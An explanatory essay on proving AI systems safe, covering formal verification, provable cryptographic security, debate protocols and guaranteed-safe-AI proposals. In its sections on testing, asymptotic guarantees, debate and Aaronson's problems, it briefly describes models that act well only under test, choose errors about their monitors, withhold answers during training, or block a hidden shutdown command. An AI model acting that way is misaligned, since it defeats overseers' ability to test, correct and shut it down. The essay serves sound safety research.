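# Proving AI Safe Before Building It, and Whether a Proof Can Guarantee a Good Outcome

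## What a proof about a computer program establishes

Formal verification is the practice of proving that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated property, usually with a proof that a computer checks. Engineers have used it on a C compiler, an operating-system kernel and some of the cryptographic code in the Chrome browser. Some theoretical computer scientists want powerful AI to meet a similar standard, with a mathematical guarantee of safety before anyone builds or runs it. Critics answer that a theorem about a computation is not a theorem about the world and cannot show that the results will be good. Both positions depend on what a proof about a program establishes, which is much less disputed.

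In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018), the computer scientist Adam Chlipala describes the method as turning computer systems into mathematical objects and then proving "theorems that we hope match our ideas of correctness". Even for a very small program, the theorem proved may not match those ideas.

### A controller for two motors

Suppose a hoist has two motors, A and B, and a power supply that can feed only one at a time. A program accepts four commands (start A, stop A, start B, stop B) and handles them one at a time. A stop command switches the named motor off. A start command switches the named motor on if the other motor is off, and otherwise has no effect. Both motors are initially off.

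The *specification* is a mathematical statement of what the system must do or must never do, in this case that A and B are never on together. The *model* is a mathematical description of the program, consisting of two on/off values, a starting state and the rules just given. The *implementation* is the compiled code on a chip, wired to two relays. The *proof* shows that the model satisfies the specification, and it applies to the implementation only if the implementation behaves as the model does.

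The proof starts with both motors off, so the specification holds at the beginning. Suppose it holds just before some command arrives. A stop command can only switch a motor off, so it cannot leave both on. A start command for A takes effect only when B is off, and B stays off. The same reasoning applies to a start command for B. So the specification still holds after the command, and therefore after any number of commands. The three allowed states (both off, only A on, only B on) and four commands make twelve cases, and checking these covers runs of every length. The three allowed states form an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system provably never leaves once inside.

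Theorems about far larger systems have the same form:

*If the assumptions hold, then every run of the model satisfies the specification.*

The proof above assumed that commands arrive one at a time. Suppose the hoist has two control panels, each with its own processor, and two operators press their start buttons at the same instant. Each processor detects that the other motor is off and switches its own motor on, so both motors run. The theorem is still true, but this hoist doesn't satisfy its assumption.

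The specification can also omit something the engineer needs. A controller that never switches on either motor satisfies it, so anyone who wants a working hoist has to add a requirement, for example that a start command takes effect whenever both motors are off. Chlipala makes the same point with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. The theorems one could prove about a program that implements it vary greatly in usefulness. One could prove that the program returns the shortest path, that it returns some path, or merely that it returns a list of points in the network.

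Chlipala is optimistic because even the weakest theorem about a program's output would rule out a buffer overflow, a fault that lets an attacker write past the end of a region of memory and often take control of the program. An attacker in control could make the program return anything, so no theorem about its output could hold. This is a good argument for proving modest properties, provided the theorem is about the code that runs and not a simplified model of it.

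### Every run and most runs

Testing checks one run at a time. With four possible commands, there are 4²⁰ sequences of twenty commands, just over a trillion. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 35 years and would still miss a fault that first appears at the twenty-first command. The twelve-case proof covers sequences of any length. However, a test runs the real hoist, including its relays, so it can expose a wiring fault that the model leaves out.

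The theorem about the controller is a *worst-case guarantee*, meaning that it holds for every allowed input, including those an adversary would choose. An average-case claim concerns inputs drawn from some probability distribution. An example would be that fewer than one in a million of the command sequences operators normally produce end with both motors on. That could be good enough for a hoist in a quiet workshop, but it offers little protection against a saboteur, who needs to find the bad sequence only once and can then send it every time.

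### Soundness and the trusted base

A method of proof is *sound* if every statement it proves is true of the model. A sound method may still fail to prove some true statements.

Let R be the set of runs the real system can show, M the set of runs the model allows, and S the set of runs that satisfy the specification. The proof establishes that M lies inside S. To conclude from this that R lies inside S, we also need R to lie inside M. A model with that property is called a *sound overapproximation* because it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and perhaps more.

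The hoist model overapproximates the operators, since it allows any command at any point, including sequences nobody would press. But it does not overapproximate the hoist with two processors, because it omits simultaneous commands. An engineer could fix the model by letting the two processors' steps interleave in any order. The proof would then fail, as it should, and the failed case would show where the fault in the program is.

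Overapproximation can cause false alarms, so a failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe. Suppose the engineer, to be careful, lets the model's reading of motor B be "on" or "off" at any moment, whether or not the motor is actually on. The model then contains runs in which both motors are on, and the proof fails even for a hoist whose sensors are perfect.

When R is the behaviour of physical equipment, no proof can establish that R lies inside M. Engineers support this claim with measurement and experience. This claim belongs to the *trusted base*, which is everything a proof takes for granted: the hardware, the compiler, the proof checker and the stated assumptions. Some proposals for AI also model the system's surroundings, using a *world model*, so the claim has to cover much more.

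Much of the work in formal verification goes into making the trusted base smaller. One place to start is how proofs are checked, because people are bad at judging long arguments on paper. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives an example. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page security proof. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof had contained an error that nobody had caught.

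Proof assistants remedy this sort of mistake. People use these programs to write specifications and proofs in a formal language, and a small core checks every step against a short list of axioms and rules. A reader who trusts the core doesn't have to trust the proof's author, who need not be human. *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, an article in The Decoder, describes a system in which a language model writes proof steps in the formal language Lean, the Lean compiler checks each one, and the model uses the error messages in its next attempt. A proof's length also matters little when a program checks every step. MIRI quotes a 2005 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, its research fellow, that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

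Chlipala describes another way to shrink the trusted base. A proof about a program normally relies on a description of the processor's instructions, and an error in that description can invalidate the result. If engineers also verify the processor and combine the two proofs into a single theorem about which bytes go in and which come out, they no longer have to trust the description, because a serious error in it would have blocked the combined proof.

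A proof about a program can't rule out failures that depend on something its model omits. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, made public in 2018, extracted secrets from processors by measuring how long operations took, and a proof can't rule out such attacks if its model leaves out time. Chlipala's answer is to add time to the model, but this kind of fix is possible only after somebody has noticed the omission.

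### Rabin's encryption scheme

Cryptographers have dealt with these distinctions for decades, under the name "provable security". Michael Rabin's *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (1979) gives an early and very clear example. In a public-key system, the owner publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps another key secret for decrypting. Rabin's public key is essentially a number n, the product of two large primes p and q, and the primes are the secret. In the system's simplest form, encrypting a message x means squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n. Decrypting means finding a square root modulo n, which is easy for someone who knows p and q. Each encrypted number has four square roots, so the owner also needs a way to tell which one was the message.

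Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt without the primes can also find the primes. Suppose a decoding procedure finds one square root modulo n in F(n) steps. We choose a random number k, square it modulo n and give the result to the procedure, which returns a root k₁. All four roots have the same square, so k₁ doesn't depend on which of them k was. With probability one half, k₁ therefore matches k modulo one of the primes and −k modulo the other. Then exactly one of the primes divides k − k₁, and that prime is the greatest common divisor of k − k₁ and n.

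For example, let n = 77 and k = 10. The square of k is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and the four square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the decoder returns 32, its difference from k is 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, a factor of n. If it returns 45, the difference is 35 and the divisor is 7. If it returns 10 or 67, the attempt fails and one tries another k. Success takes two tries on average, so the factorization takes about 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps.

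A second theorem covers decoders that work only some of the time. If a decoder succeeds on one message in a thousand, factoring n takes about 2,000 F(n) steps, which is still fast if F(n) is small. Rabin saw that this matters because a problem can be hard in the worst case, or even on average, and still be easy for one input in a hundred. A forger could have a computer search through useful messages, such as payment instructions, until it found an easy one. If factoring is hard, Rabin's theorem rules this out. Rabin knew of no such proof for RSA, the better-known system Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had published the year before. Breaking RSA was at most as hard as factoring, and possibly easier.

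Rabin's proof depends on the condition that factoring is hard, which neither he nor anyone since has proved. The evidence for it is that many people have looked for a fast method and none has published one that runs on an ordinary computer. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes what was publicly known at the end of November 2026. Shor's algorithm factors quickly but requires a quantum computer that nobody has yet built. An Anthropic engineer factored a 270-digit number in September with the help of the AI model Claude, but did it by coordinating computing power, without a new algorithm. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure.

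On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led their researchers to flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. The companies did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It is not publicly known whether factoring itself has become easier. If it has, the scheme is useless even though Rabin's proof is still correct.

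Rabin's proof turns any means of decrypting messages into a method of factoring, and that includes decryption by the key's owner. An attacker can pick a random x, square it modulo n and get the owner to decrypt the result. If the attacker sees the answer, there is an even chance that it yields p and q by the same subtraction as before. MIRI credits Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, with pointing this out soon after Rabin's report. The theorem covers an attacker who works from the public key, but not one who can have chosen messages decrypted.

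The same attack works on Rabin's digital signatures, where the owner signs a message by taking its square root. Rabin had noticed the danger but did not think it serious. His procedure scrambles each message before signing, and he also had the signer append a random suffix, of 60 bits for example, so that an attacker could not control which number the signer took the root of. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, observed that with the suffix in place, a forger no longer has a direct way to extract square roots, so the proof that forging is as hard as factoring no longer applies.

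Goldwasser and colleagues built a signature scheme with both properties, which many cryptographers had concluded was impossible. They proved that, if factoring is hard, an attacker who obtains signatures on messages of their choice, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures, cannot feasibly forge a signature on another message. They also complained that authors had been calling schemes "secure" without stating against what kind of attack, and they classified attacks and ways to break a scheme. Rabin's theorem was correct, but its specification and model of the attacker were too narrow, and improving them led to a better theorem.

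That theorem has limits too. Security proofs usually leave out the power a computer draws and the radiation it gives off while it decrypts, although attackers can sometimes recover secrets from them. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes (2007) go further and argue that the theorem-and-proof style is often of limited relevance to the security of public-key systems and leads to misleading papers. The history of Rabin's scheme supports them more about the word "secure" than about the theorems, because the proof made the chosen-message attack easy to see.

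### Why a trained neural network is harder

A neural network is also a mathematical object. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function and repeats this through many layers. Apart from rounding differences between machines, the weights and the input determine the output exactly. So people can state theorems about a network, and they have proved some.

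The first difficulty is writing the specification. The hoist's takes one line, but a network that finds pedestrians in photographs would need a formula that determines, for every possible array of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, which is why engineers trained a network on examples instead of writing a program. They can state narrower properties, for instance that changing the pixels of one particular photograph by less than a given amount never changes the network's answer. Proving this gives a worst-case guarantee, but only for images close to that photograph, and the network's answer may still be wrong.

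The proof is also harder to find for a neural network. The hoist program's author included the condition "if the other motor is off" to meet the specification, and the proof uses that condition. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce errors on examples, without producing such conditions for a proof to use. Researchers therefore often use overapproximation, which replaces each input with a range of values and calculates what range can come out of each layer. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units each pass it on unchanged, and a third subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The true result is always 0, but a calculation that tracks only the ranges gives anything from −1 to 1 because it doesn't record that both values came from the same x. The bound is sound but loose, and the looseness can build up over many layers until the bound excludes nothing. Methods that track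 such connections give tighter bounds but need more computation.

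## The case for proving safety before building

Proofs about trained networks are hard to find, and testing takes less effort. Theorists who still want a proof argue that testing fails in the cases that matter most, when someone or something is searching for a failure or when nobody can undo the first failure. They also cite cryptography, where researchers made progress against determined opponents by first defining exactly what an opponent can do.

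### What a million clean tests establish

Suppose a company tests an AI system a million times, on a random sample of the inputs it will receive in use, and sees no failures. If the system fails with probability p on each input, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. At a billion uses a day, a rate of 3 in a million would mean 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure, and the company would have to start again after any change to the system.

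A bound like this is good enough for many products, but it assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests, and an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't. Suppose the system misbehaves only when a message contains one particular string of ten letters. There are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings, so a million tests that each included a random one would have less than a one in a hundred million chance of hitting the bad string, but someone who knows the string can cause a failure every time.

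A capable system might break the assumption without an attacker's help, by behaving well whenever it detects a test. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Scott Aaronson expects that any model a reputable company releases will have professed good intentions during testing, so what matters is whether it acts on them afterwards. If the model can tell tests from real use, even a million passed tests give no upper bound on its failure rate in use, because they sampled only its behaviour under test.

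Shafi Goldwasser, one of the three cryptographers behind the signature scheme described above, similarly considers provable guarantees fundamental because AI is an attractive target for attack. She advises the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Another adviser, Andrea Lincoln, says such guarantees suit any problem where the solution must withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a process that searches for whatever scores well, including answers that exploit flaws in the test.

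Good behaviour can also fail to carry over to new tasks without any deception. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the podcast 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a model that DeepMind trained around 2022 to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the researchers also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions without racist remarks but would readily write racist poems. Irving allows that better models may generalise better, but thinks AI companies rely on this too much.

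### Failures that nobody can correct

Engineers normally repair the faults that tests miss once they appear. This works only if someone notices the fault in time and knows how to fix it. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), doubts that either will hold for very powerful AI. In an interview with Will Petillo, she described AI companies as tweaking their systems until each problem goes away, an approach that fails when a problem is catastrophic or has no obvious fix. She doesn't expect measured trends to give enough warning, because behaviour can change abruptly, like water turning to ice, and people with a trend line but no theory have no reason to expect the change.

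An example of Kosoy's shows why learning from mistakes can't always help. An agent has two actions, A and B. In one possible world, A leads to a good state and B to a bad one, both permanent. In another, the outcomes are swapped. The agent can find out which world it is in only by acting, and it can't then change the outcome.

Learning theorists judge an agent by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. In many settings without irreversible steps, they can prove that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. No agent can guarantee that here. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state 0, and the agent chooses A with probability a. Its expected regret per step is 1 − a in the first world and a in the second, so in at least one of them it loses at least half the reward on average, however long it runs. Kosoy calls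 such irreversible steps *traps*.

An agent can avoid a trap only if it has some information about the trap beforehand. This is a good reason to do theory before building. It is also a warning to theorists, because a proof can't supply that information and someone has to put it in as an assumption.

### Defining the attacker first

Cryptographers have always had opponents who choose where and when to attack, and the history of Rabin's scheme shows how much cryptographers gained by defining those opponents precisely. Kosoy wants something similar for AI. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she writes that a proof of safety within a model wouldn't bring complete confidence, but would reduce the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions. An informal argument, by contrast, can contain an error or an unstated assumption at any step. The proof's assumptions would still need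 checking, because the proof doesn't apply if they are false. A provably secure protocol, for example, doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday. Checking the assumptions would be a lot of work, and might call on physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

Informal arguments also get weaker as they get longer. If each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a ten-step argument has about a 99% chance of being sound, while a ten-thousand-step argument has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The steps of a proof in a consistent system are not independent sources of failure, a difference Yudkowsky discussed in a 2005 comment that MIRI quotes. His example was processor design. No known algorithm could prove a processor correct unaided within the age of the universe, but if people choose the intermediate results, a machine can verify the whole proof.

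Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that rewrites its own code. If each rewrite carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a harmful error, the chance of getting through a thousand rewrites without one is about 37%. If the system had to prove each rewrite correct before making it, the risk would no longer build up in this way. The remaining risk is common to all the rewrites and lies in the trusted base and the specification. If the specification is wrong, the system will preserve the mistake through every rewrite.

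MIRI's position in 2013 was that a design people have proved correct "might work", and one they haven't "definitely won't work". The failures of provably secure cryptography support the first claim. The second is much stronger, and MIRI's post gives little argument for it beyond the stakes. In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy argues that almost any search for systems that succeed at open-ended tasks will eventually find capable agents, as evolution did, but that nothing comparable pushes those agents towards human values, which are a very small target. That is a reason to expect an unproved design to fail, but not to be certain it will. MIRI didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AI system, and suggested that a proof might cover only its top layer of control.

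MIRI has since turned mainly to public outreach and policy because, according to Kosoy, it thinks too little time is left for the theory. Some research in its style continues elsewhere. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant as members of a group that will look for new theory about minds. Gillen argues that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations nobody has yet seen, but that those working on AI can't.

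### Kosoy's theory of agents

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme that aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents. She defines an agent as any system that learns models of the world and uses them to plan towards goals. She deliberately includes people in this definition, because an AI has to interpret its users as agents with goals to learn what they value.

The agenda starts from AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. It updates these weights as it observes the world and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because some of the programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. It also wouldn't be safe, because it would pursue whatever reward it had. Much of the agenda is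 working out what AIXI lacks and trying to supply it.

AIXI assumes the true environment is among its hypotheses, but a real agent can't hold an exact model of a world bigger than itself, and two agents that each try to simulate the other end up in an infinite loop. Kosoy and Alexander Appel address this with *infra-Bayesianism*. Roughly, a hypothesis becomes a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each plan by the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan. If it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time, it values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 40 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails at 30 cents. A guarantee based on this worst case applies to any world that fits the partial description, however complicated the rest of that world is.

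AIXI's goals also depend only on what it observes. People care about things they never see, such as how many others suffer from malaria, so Kosoy wants a theory in which an agent's goals can refer to such things. She has sketched what she describes as a hypothetical design, Physicalist Superimitation, for an AI that would learn its user's values and act on them.

One of Kosoy's proposals for dealing with traps is to start an agent with some actions that people already know to be safe. The agent may discover more safe actions by exploring these, and then explore those to find others. The guarantee would compare the agent's performance with that of the best policy that uses only safe actions discoverable in this way. Kosoy expects that an agent with a realistic range of hypotheses could identify new safe actions only approximately.

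She sees several routes from this theory to engineering. Someone may develop a mathematical theory of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, which could be combined with the theory of agents to prove things about systems like today's. Or the theory of agents may lead to new learning algorithms that come with guarantees. If neither happens, engineers could still design practical systems by analogy with simpler ones that have proofs, although the proofs would not apply to the practical systems. They did this with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network and resembles an older method that mathematicians understand well.

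So far the agenda has produced theorems about learning, but none showing that an AI system is safe. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* appears in the PMLR proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, and the 2026 *Conference Program* lists a talk by Kosoy, *Ambiguous Online Learning*. In 2023 she wrote that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole endeavour, but that most of the work lay ahead and a solution might not arrive in time. The effort is tiny. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's unsuccessful request for money to hire a third researcher, put CORAL's spending over the previous year at about $400,000.

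### Guarantees in the limit

In 2025, the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose a less ambitious kind of proof. An *asymptotic guarantee* is a proof that a training process will meet a specification given enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good data from people. The team thinks experiments on current models may not provide enough evidence about much stronger ones, and full formal verification may be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee would be one part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, and experiments would have to show that a real training run comes close enough to the theoretical limit.

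The team chose honesty as its first specification. A deceptive system can hide its other flaws, while people could ask an honest one whether a plan would cause harm.

Learning theory already has guarantees of roughly this form. They typically show that a trained system will answer all but a small fraction ε of questions correctly. UK AISI's team doesn't consider that sufficient. If ε is one in a million, a system that answers a billion questions gets a thousand wrong. Random errors will mostly be on questions of little importance. But a system that can choose its errors could make all thousand on important questions, such as whether the software that monitors it has a flaw. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so the guarantee holds in both. One partial remedy is to average over many outputs so that nothing important depends on a single answer.

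### A theorem about debate

The team's main candidate for training honest systems is *debate*, which Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge decides who wins. The judge may be unable to answer the question directly, but the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until they reach a point the judge can check.

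In experiments at OpenAI with human debaters, the dishonest side could cheat by giving a long, plausible argument containing an error that neither side could find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a number N that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says that N is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that N isn't prime, so they know one of the claims must be false. But to identify the false one, the honest debater would have to factor N.

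*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proves a theorem for debates that keep such arguments out. One debater, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question. She also splits it into smaller questions and answers those, and an agreed rule combines her answers. The other debater, Bob, can object that the result is too sensitive to errors in the smaller answers, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller questions at random, which Alice must then split. After d rounds, a human answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

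For example, suppose people would accept a claim if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false by this standard, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers those are, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding one.

The general measure of sensitivity works as follows. Give each of Alice's smaller answers a weight of zero or more, so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this. Here a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is enough, which makes the sensitivity 66/17, or about 3.9. Let ρ be the highest sensitivity the rules allow. Then:

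*If Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses.*

The proof is short. If Alice's answer is wrong, some of her smaller answers must be wrong too, and correcting them would change the result. The wrong answers therefore have a combined weight of at least 1, while the weight of all the answers is at most ρ. Bob picks each question with a probability proportional to its weight, so he picks one she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in each later round, so after d rounds Alice is defending a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and the human sees that it is false.

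With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and 293 debates have a 99% chance. If each question splits into 99 smaller ones, checking everything would take 99³ human judgements, almost a million.

The theorem assumes that the human answers the final questions correctly and that the combining rule is right. A second theorem shows that an honest Alice always wins if she can answer all the smaller questions and find a way to split the original question that stays within the limit. Some true claims don't meet these conditions. For example, if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the result, so the sensitivity is 50 and Alice loses even though she is right. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements all being correct.

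This guarantee holds in the worst case, whereas the 2025 theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers the same class of problems only on average over the questions. A worst-case guarantee is needed for a system that can choose which questions to get wrong. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can need substantially fewer human answers if it treats human judgement as a black box that only gives answers.

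Proofs in this field can contain errors, like any others. An earlier preprint of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem, and three of the paper's present authors found and fixed it. Machine checking would guard against such errors, and a version of one theorem from the earlier *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) exists in Lean.

### From the theorem to a trained system

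The debate theorem shows that honesty is the best strategy for both sides, but not that training will find that strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) began to study whether it will in November, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Pathak works at CORAL, and the paper analyzes protocols that UK AISI has backed, using the sort of learning theory Kosoy uses. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards in advance and have to learn them from verdicts. Opposing debaters can never learn to answer some problems, although they would make only a fixed number of mistakes on them if they cooperated.

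A judge's errors can multiply the learner's mistakes. For any number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues constructed problems where the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gets k debates wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answer after each attempt, k wrong answers lead to about k mistakes plus a smaller term. So a judge who errs in 1% of debates could leave the system wrong far more often than that, and further training might never close the gap. This seems a more serious problem for debate than the sensitivity limit, since human judges do make errors.

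*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the Alignment Project, includes the problem of judges who are systematically wrong about certain topics. It also includes *exploration hacking*, where a model withholds its best answers during training so that training can't reinforce them.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work a human judge has to do. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads only where to look and checks that step. For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, though this result is for a model in which the debaters have unlimited computing power.

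In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They instead use a single untrusted system and cryptographic tools, and they begin by defining what a cheating system can do. Some of their protocols hold against a cheater with unlimited computing power, and others only against one with a feasible amount. The protocols work if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers changed, or if the source of the answers has a simple algebraic form. Some condition like these is necessary, because earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that no protocol of this type can cover every computation. If one wrong answer can change the result, the checker may have to check every answer.

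These are real theorems, but they are about idealised debaters and provers. Irving said in mid-2026 that nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that the current methods for supervising AI with AI would keep working for superintelligence. Li and colleagues' theorem came later, but it covers only arguments of limited sensitivity and doesn't establish whether training succeeds. In June, Irving and others from UK AISI's alignment team founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Its founders write that, ideally, people would develop a way to build superintelligence together with a proof that it was safe, and only then build it. They expect to settle for much less. They aim to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, and don't plan to prove them for neural networks themselves. They hope to raise $100–150 million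 initially and have AI systems do much of the research.

### Aaronson's collection of problems

Aaronson has no programme of this kind. He spent two years at OpenAI and now runs a group on theory and alignment at the University of Texas at Austin, where Li and Xun also work. In his 2025 talk, he said that progress in alignment was almost entirely empirical, and that the fear is that methods supported only by experiments will stop working against a superintelligence. After several years, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can do about this, but he offered a set of problems where theory has helped or might help.

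Aaronson's best-known contribution is a watermark for text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then picks one at random. His scheme keeps those probabilities but makes the choice using random-looking numbers generated from a secret key. Readers notice no loss of quality, and anyone with the key can later detect the pattern with high confidence. Google uses a very similar method, but OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's. Like Rabin's first theorem, the scheme doesn't cover everything an opponent can do. For example, a student can evade detection by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program.

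Several of Aaronson's other problems need a definition before anyone can prove anything. A developer might hide a shutdown command in a model so well that the model itself couldn't find it, but the model could still wrap itself in code that blocks any such command. Nobody has a good definition of a backdoor that a model can't remove without damaging itself. Aaronson and the student John Dunbar proved which random neural networks, among those far wider than they are deep, give nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. Their result is a preliminary step toward answering Christiano's question of whether there is always a checkable reason when a network never produces a bad output.

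Aaronson would also like theorems about how a model behaves on inputs unlike those in its training, because he sees alignment as this kind of problem. Learning theorists explained in the 1980s why a system that does well on a sample will do well on more inputs of the same kind. No one yet has a comparable explanation of what happens when the inputs change, which is the case the million tests did not settle.

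He remains hopeful about debate, but sees an obvious difficulty. The classical theorems behind it all start from a precise mathematical statement, and someone would have to write one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suspects that writing it is about 90% of the problem. Li and colleagues avoid this by letting the human judge's answers define what is true. That can work for a question about 99 papers, which breaks down into pieces a person can check. Nobody has shown how to break down the question of whether an AI system will behave well for years after its release.

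## Proving safety inside a model of the world: guaranteed safe AI

In the debate theorems, people still judge what is true or safe. Another group of researchers wants to write that judgement down in advance as a mathematical specification and to prove that an AI system's actions will meet it within a mathematical model of its surroundings. Such a guarantee would cover what happens after the program produces its output, such as whether a robot hits someone or a new virus infects people.

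### Hardware that runs only proven code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest version of the proposal, calling it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's. The paper starts from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. As with proof assistants, nobody has to trust the author, which could even be a hostile AI system. Finding the proof may take an enormous search, but checking it takes little computation. One checker for the proof language Metamath is 300 lines of Python.

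Tegmark and Omohundro extend this idea to machines. A chip would run only code that had a valid proof. A drone, robot or laboratory instrument would check each action against formal rules before taking it, and further rules would limit changes to those rules. All providers of powerful hardware would have to follow a worldwide standard of this kind. AI would help discover algorithms, write code and find proofs, while people kept control of the specifications. They expect that the finished programs generally won't be neural networks, because a network's inner workings seem too messy to verify. Instead, AI would write ordinary code or extract it from what a network had learned.

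Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Under their scheme, every stage would require a proof of safety. The design system would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would start without a proof.

These requirements vary widely in difficulty. One of the easier goals in the paper is a computer that nobody can get into without valid credentials. This concerns only which inputs unlock a machine, so it is the same kind of property as the one in the hoist example. No analysis of a chip or a program can establish that it is "safe for humans", because that depends on what happens to human bodies. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible, but this protects people only from what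 the specification forbids, and only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. They put off the question of how to specify something like "don't drive humanity extinct".

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question at length. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overapproximate these effects where feasible. The specification should express the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a probability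 bound or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification within the world model.

Suppose a robot arm and a worker share a factory floor, and the arm's controller should send a stop command whenever a sensor reports someone within 1.6 metres. An engineer can prove from the program alone that it does, because the property relates the program's inputs to its outputs. To prove that the arm never hits the worker, the engineer also has to know how far the arm travels before it stops and how fast the worker can move. These facts aren't in the program, so they have to come from a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that without a world model, one can verify relations between inputs and outputs, but not between inputs and outcomes.

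Say the arm takes half a second to stop and moves at most half a metre in that time, while a worker moving at up to 2 metres per second covers at most 1 metre. Together they close at most 1.5 of the 1.6 metres, so the arm can't hit the worker if its brake works. If the brake fails at most once in a million stops, the chance of a collision is at most one in a million each time the worker comes near.

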